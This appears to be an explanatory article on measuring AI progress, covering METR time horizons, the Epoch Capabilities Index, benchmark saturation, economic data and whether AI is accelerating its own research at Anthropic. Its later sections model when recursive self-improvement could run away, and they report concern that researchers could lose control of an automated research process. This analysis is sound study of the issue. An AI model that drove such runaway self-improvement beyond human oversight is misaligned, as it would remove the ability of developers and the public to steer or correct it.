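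### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. METR assembled self-contained tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The easiest take a person seconds and the hardest more than a day.

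METR times professionals with about five years' experience, on average, as they attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the models. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the set it adopted in January 2026, and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

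Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, a depends on the model's ability, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and each doubling of task length halves the model's odds of success. Its odds are 1 to 1 on a 16-hour task, 2 to 1 (67%) on an 8-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a 4-hour task, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. The results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are close to this. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon is about 4 hours on the 80% version of the graph.

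The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about ten minutes. METR has not measured this horizon, which would take many more very short tasks according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but it expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler rule, in which the chance of failure is constant for each minute of the task. His rule gives horizons of about five hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. Under either rule, a model that completes half of all two-day tasks is highly reliable only on very short ones.

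### From four minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
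| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR (2026) published the first five figures in January. In March it corrected a statistical mistake and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. In January METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. Progress may have sped up, but luck and the choice of tasks have more influence on a short series. When METR switched to its new set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because its estimates for GPT-4 dropped and its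 estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Nguyen and Fithian found that AI systems have hardly more trouble with tasks that take people 30 minutes than with tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models covered that easier range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, at about 40 minutes in December 2024. The small difference in difficulty between these tasks may explain some of the rapid growth measured from 2023 or 2024, although Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

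Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling times moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the points on the graph move up or down together and the slope stays the same. The slope would be wrong if METR had used stronger testers on the harder tasks, but outsiders can't check whether it did without more data.

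By 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks.

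In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. METR also tested judgment by asking models to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

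### How the graph became a date for AGI

The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* described investors and researchers studying METR's graph "with Talmudic intensity" and AI companies competing for the highest point on it. Many readers treated the graph as a countdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, said the current rate suggested that AGI was about three years away, even though it expected growth to slow.

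The graph has no point marked AGI, so anyone who wants a date has to choose a horizon that would count as AGI. Starting from 16 hours and doubling every four months, models would reach a working month (167 hours) in about 14 months, a working year (2,000 hours) in 28 months and a ten-year project in 41 months. The choice of horizon alone moves the date by more than two years. Anyone projecting a date this way must also assume that skill at these tasks carries over to other work. Kwa and colleagues wrote more cautiously that if their results held for real software tasks, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

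METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's daily work. The people it timed had never seen the projects before, so their times resemble a new employee's. Most jobs also involve working with other people and meeting goals that a program can't score. A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

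Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are artificial and the human testers were few and unrepresentative. These are good reasons to doubt that a 16-hour horizon means 16 hours of real work, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend, which held up when others reanalysed the data. In May 2026, when the Mythos result caused alarm online, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that METR's tasks were still hard enough to challenge the model at 80% or 95%.

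AI models appear to handle much shorter tasks in real work than METR's graph implies. Using data released by OpenAI and Google, Ramez Naam estimated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's graph were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. The rest presumably reflects how messy real work is.

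Performance on real work is improving too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that its staff may have assigned different tasks as the agents improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the improvement.

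### One score from many tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If two models have taken different tests, their marks are not directly comparable, but a third model that has taken both tests can show which was harder. Epoch does this for all models and tests at once. It assumes that a model's expected mark on a test is

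1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. It then finds the values that best reproduce the known marks. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should get half marks. To fix the scale, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A point on this scale has no everyday meaning, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A rise of 15 points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months, which fits METR's trend. The two measures are not fully independent, though, because both rely heavily on tasks that a machine can grade.

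GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and o1 about 142 in December 2024. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

The public series has not clearly accelerated again. Jaeho Lee of Epoch, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra a score of 166, and another Epoch page gives 167. That is a gain of 16 or 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, or 15 to 16 points a year. Epoch estimates, with data up to September 2026, that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could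 see a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. METR found the near-doubling at Anthropic in the company's internal index, which includes unreleased models.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Astra has the highest score on mathematics, 170, but its 164 on software engineering is below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A high score does not guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

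### How long a hard test lasts

In July 2025 Epoch released Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors and issued a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026. In September, 14 months after the original release, Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models.

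Scores on a test can rise this quickly without any sudden leap in ability. Suppose that models' odds of solving a typical problem double every two months. Going from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 95% (19 to 1) takes 8.5 doublings, or 17 months. Before that the score is close to zero, and afterwards it has almost no room to rise. Someone who watches only this test will see years of near-zero scores followed by an apparent breakthrough, even if the models improved at the same rate throughout.

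Scores can also depend on the software used to run a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people can solve without instructions, the best model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The test was solved within six months only if the higher score is accepted.

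### A countdown in seconds per word

In 2022 Translated, a translation company in Rome, proposed measuring progress toward the singularity by how long professional translators take to correct each word of a machine translation. In the company's records, the average fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2 seconds in 2022. Correcting another person's translation takes about one second per word. Translated extrapolated the trend and expected machine translation to reach that level within the decade.

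The time translators take to correct text fell from 3.5 seconds to two in seven years, or about 0.21 seconds a year. If it keeps falling by that amount each year, it will take another 4.7 years to reach the one-second target, in late 2026 or early 2027. If it falls by a constant percentage instead, halving from two seconds to one will take 8.7 years, which moves the date to about 2031. The straight-line projection cannot hold indefinitely, because it would reach zero at about that same date.

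Reaching one second per word would mean that editors find a machine's translation as easy to correct as a colleague's. It would not show that the machine could do anything except translate, or that it could improve itself. The time per word can also fall because editors get better software or become less fussy. Like METR's graph, the line measures progress at one kind of work, and the link to the singularity is Translated's interpretation.

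### Nordhaus's tests

An intelligence explosion that transformed the world should eventually appear in economic statistics. In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity, by which he meant growth that keeps accelerating as computers and software replace other inputs. Whether this happens depends on how readily people substitute cheap computing for everything else.

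Suppose a company spends $10 on computing and $90 on other things, and the price of computing halves. If it buys the same amount as before, it spends $5, and computing falls from 10% of its costs to about 5%, so further progress in computing matters less and less. If the company finds so many new uses that it buys three times as much, it spends $15, and the share rises to about 14%. The fastest-improving part of the economy comes to dominate the economy only in the second case.

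Nordhaus applied seven tests to economic data, mostly American. If computing were driving the economy toward a singularity, productivity and wage growth should accelerate, for example, and capital such as machines and software should earn a growing share of income. The data failed five of the tests. The other two trends moved in the predicted direction, but so slowly that growth would not rise sharply for roughly another century. He concluded that the singularity was not near. His data ended before ChatGPT's release, so they don't show whether the answer has changed since.

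### The economy in 2026

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September, up from a little over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Together these equal about 0.4% of US GDP. Building data centres also adds to economic growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion, but this spending would count towards output even if the AI proved useless.

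Adoption has been slower. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

American output per hour grew by roughly 2% to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, which is healthy but not unusual. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they saw no widespread displacement.

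### Why fast progress and ordinary growth can coexist

Economists often point out that a new technology can take decades to raise productivity. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Many owners had replaced a steam engine with one large motor, and the big gains came after they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own. Companies may likewise need years to reorganise their work around AI.

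Models may also be less useful than their test scores suggest. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the job only 11% of the time unless someone catches the mistakes. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argued that the Mythos record would not by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Official statistics may miss some benefits, such as a free answer that saves someone a trip to a lawyer, but they would hardly miss the kind of growth that Altman and Amodei describe.

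Bottlenecks are the explanation that best fits the study of programmers. If AI makes coding much faster but people still have to decide what to build, test it and find customers, most of the extra code will not become extra products. Similarly, if AI can do 5% of the work in an economy, making that work ten times cheaper cuts total costs by 4.5%, and making it a thousand times cheaper cuts them by just under 5%. A huge improvement on a test may therefore add almost nothing to output.

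If delay is the main explanation, the earliest adopters should pull ahead within a few years, and McKinsey's flat figure for profits is weak evidence against this. If bottlenecks are the main explanation, growth could stay ordinary for a long time and then rise steeply. When AI does half of all work at almost no cost, workers can produce twice as much as before, provided they can move to the work that is left. At 90% they can produce ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times.

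## Is AI now speeding up its own development, and could the process run away?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. METR judged in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration came from AI. The process would run away only if each gain in AI sped up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next gain. Nine researchers estimated in September 2026 that this feedback was not yet that strong, though it was getting stronger. METR's report provides evidence about how much AI now contributes to research, but the public version contains little about how fast new discoveries are getting harder.

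### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked on its assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures for the computing power used in training, and records of how efficient its algorithms had become. According to passages that Zvi reproduces, METR also saw how much code people were producing and how much the company spent on running AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 employees. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic shortened before publication.

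METR's 1.9-fold figure for Anthropic's internal index includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its technical report on Haiku 5.5, a released model. METR said its figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

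Most of the METR team think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which can't account for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

METR first checked whether the acceleration came from training compute, the computing power used to train a model, since more of it usually produces a better model. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but no faster than before, so METR was confident that it had not caused the acceleration. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI supplies about 0.8 of the extra year, and without AI, the company would move about 1.2 times as fast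 as before. This estimate applies only to October 2026, because METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the assessment or see the full report.)

### Why the estimate could be wrong

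The index measures well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Much useful work is harder to grade. METR's *Notes* summarizes an earlier study, which found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. This would make METR's growth estimate too high only if models were improving faster at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers. If maintainers always rejected half, real ability would grow as fast as the test scores.

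Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration would be Anthropic catching up with other companies. For example, if a typical company's index rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and Anthropic's rose by 12, a 1.9-fold acceleration would bring Anthropic to about 23 points a year, only 1.5 times the typical rate.

METR also said its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. If AI takes over more research tasks, the pace could rise again before anyone has properly measured the current pace.

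Outsiders can't evaluate most of these points. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder whose response ETV Bharat reprinted, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He may be right if the causes are as effective as METR believes, but readers still have to rely on METR's account of them.

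There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The result also went against METR's earlier view that a marked acceleration was unlikely, because discoveries get harder and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power.

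### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic publishes a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. By this index, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in Claude's judgment could affect both the work and the score. The index also doesn't account for how much the work matters, so an assistant could lead a quarter of a laboratory's experiments without having any of its important ideas.

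Extrapolating this series gives different dates depending on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead half of the work by February 2027 and all of it by February 2028. If instead the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work keep growing at the same percentage rate, it will lead half by about October 2026 and 90% within another four months. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

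In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the policy requires two years of ordinary progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Doubling the productivity of researchers is not enough. The company's account changed quickly that autumn:

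| When | Where | Pace, or verdict on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speedup below 2 times |
| September | Technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | Technical report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| November 9 | Technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, though Anthropic is unsure |
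| November 10 | Filing for Anthropic's sale of shares | Threshold met, judging by expected progress |

METR also reviewed the August risk report and said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By METR's calculation, figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, which is still below two but closer to it than the public version suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, lean towards thinking it had not.

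The two November statements from Anthropic are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress, including models it has yet to build. The policy lets the company act on what it expects because test scores show an acceleration only months after the research that caused it. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is even harder to check than a redacted measurement, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

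A company about to sell shares may want investors to hear that its research is accelerating, but it also has to warn them about risks and can be sued if it leaves one out. The same filing warned that people at Anthropic might lose sight of parts of their own research process and find it hard to control, which is not something a company would usually advertise.

### Employees who feel twelve times as productive

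Anthropic employees reported much larger gains than METR found. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company.

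METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reported a trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, these programmers took 119 minutes with it and thought they had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of this size would only reduce 12 to 8, so it would not come close to explaining away the claims at Anthropic. It is more worrying that experienced people could not tell whether the tool was speeding them up or slowing them down. Nobody has shown that such errors stay the same size as the tools improve.

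The trial tested tools from early 2025, and METR (2026) has since collected newer data. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among programmers returning from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, though the margin of error for both estimates included no effect. The true gains were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, or held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. The new data therefore left out many of the cases in which AI would have helped most.

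Surveys are easier to run but harder to interpret. METR's *Featured Research* summarises one in which 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) warned that people find complex numerical questions hard to answer accurately, and it asked about speed and value separately. A researcher who makes 12 charts in the time that one used to take is 12 times as fast at making charts, but the gain in value is smaller if only two of the charts were needed.

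In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much the Mythos Preview model had raised their output. The median estimate was fourfold, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

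### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic also reported that its developers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. But Kwa (2026) argued that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

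A simple calculation shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose that research output depends on code and everything else, and that code has an exponent of one third. Eight times as much code then doubles research output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If the exponent is one fifth, the same increase in code multiplies output by only about 1.5.

Cotra worked in the opposite direction, from METR's result back to the pace of the researchers' work. A model's ability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose each used to contribute half a unit of progress. If total progress doubles to two units while compute still contributes half a unit, algorithms must contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. Cotra estimates the increase at 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

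Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and AI does not automatically give them more of it. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and experiments matter about equally. Under the model she uses, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then requires 4 to 9 times as much research work, the square of the speedup. She raises this to roughly 10 times, close to the 12 that employees reported, because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

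The match is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's answer is very sensitive to the weight given to researchers' work. If work has a weight of three quarters and experiments a quarter, a 2.5-fold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress requires a 3.4-fold increase in work. If the weights are reversed, it requires a 39-fold increase. Cotra says that a figure substantially above or below 10 is plausible. Her argument does show that a doubling of the pace of progress is consistent with researchers being sped up by far more than a factor of two.

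A few months earlier, in May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* was more cautious. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

### The papers that failed with the original authors

If AI were about to replace researchers rather than assist them, it should be able to take a research question and produce a result that experts accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested this by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' work.

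The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question too harshly. The models are also older than those behind METR's latest figures. Still, the pattern is consistent with what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and with METR's test of judgment, in which its staff found no use for the evaluations that AI models had designed. An assistant that does all the engineering can make its users much faster even if nobody would accept its conclusions.

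### When does a loop run away?

A small model shows what a runaway process would require. Let A stand for AI's capability, measured so that it makes sense to speak of doubling it, as with the efficiency of algorithms. Let R stand for research effort. Suppose that

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes with more effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, rather than by 2, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder discoveries become as A rises. Each doubling of A cuts the growth that the same effort produces to about 71% of what it was if β is 0.5, and to about 54% if β is 0.9.

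If AI does all the research, and an AI twice as capable does twice as much research, then effort is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises with A only if λ is greater than β.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, so each doubling takes less time than the last. With β at 0.9, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81. AI still does all the research and keeps improving, but each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last.

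A runaway loop could still take months or years. If each doubling is 1.07 times as fast as the one before, infinitely many doublings take about 15 times as long as the first. Cunningham, whose work is discussed next, cites a measure by which algorithms became 700 times as efficient between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months. Suppose AI has already cut this to three months. The model would then reach infinity, on paper, in nearly four years. If λ were 1 instead of 0.6, it would take about ten months.

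Cotra's article carries the warning that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. By this model, such speed requires λ to exceed β by a wide margin, and not merely to exceed it. (Real growth would of course stop short of infinity in either case, since chips, electricity and the laws of physics all impose limits.)

In the model, a temporary boost in growth could also look like a runaway. Suppose new tools triple research effort once, and effort then stays at that level. If λ is 0.6, growth immediately becomes 3^0.6, or 1.9, times as fast, about the increase that METR found in Anthropic's index. But growth falls nearly back to its old rate after A doubles once if β is 0.9, or twice if β is 0.5.

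### How strong is the loop now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) extended this model and tried to estimate its parameters. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs, which they call "self-sustaining acceleration". Their model shows that machines able to design better machines might not produce the intelligence explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow, because discoveries may become harder or a necessary input may run short.

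They describe two loops. In the first, better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds further improvements. They describe the strength of each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities of the second loop's two links, then add the result to the first loop's elasticity. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates on its own.

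The simple model is a special case in which the first loop has a strength of 1 − β and the second has a strength of λ when AI does all the research. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, just above the threshold. With β at 0.9, the total is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, below it. If people remain essential to part of the work, the second loop is weaker and the total falls.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that for the feedback loop to run away, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Productivity doubles every five points at the first rate and every eight at the second. By Naam's rule of thumb, the time horizon, or the length of tasks AI can handle, also doubles every five points. So researchers would have to become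 twice as productive each time AI could handle tasks twice as long.

The 9% estimate is rough. It relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and if they overestimate this, as the programmers in METR's trial did, the true figure is lower. But the figure also seems to have been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In METR's report, Anthropic's employees said in a Slack poll that their productivity had doubled within a few months. Their answers are too weak a basis for an update, because the result depends on what "a few months" means. If the company's index has the same scale as the public one and is rising by 30 points a year, it rises five points in two months and eight in a little over three. The loop would therefore be above the threshold if productivity doubled in less than two months, and below it if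 doubling took four. A better update would use the redacted records of how much each model contributed to research, which are close to what Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish.

Naam, whose estimates of what AI can do in real work were far below METR's, is much more sceptical. He claims that the loop is five to ten times too weak to run away. Applied to the 15% threshold, his claim would mean that each index point now raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%, though he may not have had the same quantity in mind. At that rate, a rise of 30 points would make researchers 1.6 to 2.4 times as productive.

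METR's finding counts against such a low estimate of AI's contribution, at least at Anthropic. By Cotra's reasoning, AI must have sped up researchers by about four times or more to produce the acceleration. METR's public report provides evidence about how much AI contributes, but Naam's conclusion also depends on how much it would need to contribute, which depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Someone who thinks they get harder quickly (a high β) could accept everything METR found and still expect the process to slow down.

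### Running out of easy discoveries

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise diminishing returns, meaning that each advance tends to require more research than the last. There is good evidence for this in other fields. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar results in fields from farming to semiconductors, and note that studies of software and AI algorithms also find that progress would slow without a feedback loop or ever more effort.

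Diminishing returns alone don't settle whether the process can run away, because AI that does research adds to the research effort. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, the number of researchers working on Moore's law doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. For growth to stay steady in the simple model, 4λ must equal 21β, so β was only about a fifth of λ. If chips could have done the research, and doubling the transistors had doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated despite diminishing returns. Garicano and Imas's point therefore holds only if returns diminish faster than AI adds to the research effort, which has to be measured for AI in particular.

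METR looked for diminishing returns at Anthropic and saw no strong ones. It also saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the view that AI research is about to get much harder, but METR is not confident in these findings because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so Garicano and Imas can't examine it.

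A year may also be too short to reveal even steep diminishing returns, because effort can grow much faster than A while AI is taking over more research tasks. That source of growth will be used up if Claude's share of the work rises from a quarter to nearly all of it. Only then would the growth rate depend mainly on whether λ exceeds β.

Computing power could become a limit too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on ever larger computers, and that shortages of electricity or money could slow the growth of computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but the acceleration might still depend on training compute continuing to grow.

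### Is AI research like mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that AI research resembles mathematics. The comparison supports the expectation of a runaway, since AI needed little more than a year to master FrontierMath's hardest problems. If AI masters AI research as quickly, the obstacles that keep people involved may not last long.

The comparison works best when a researcher can state the goal as a number. METR has studied one example, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Anyone can time an entry, so an agent can try many ideas and keep the ones that help, just as it can try many proofs and keep the one that a program accepts. A large part of AI research is similar, such as making training methods more efficient or code faster.

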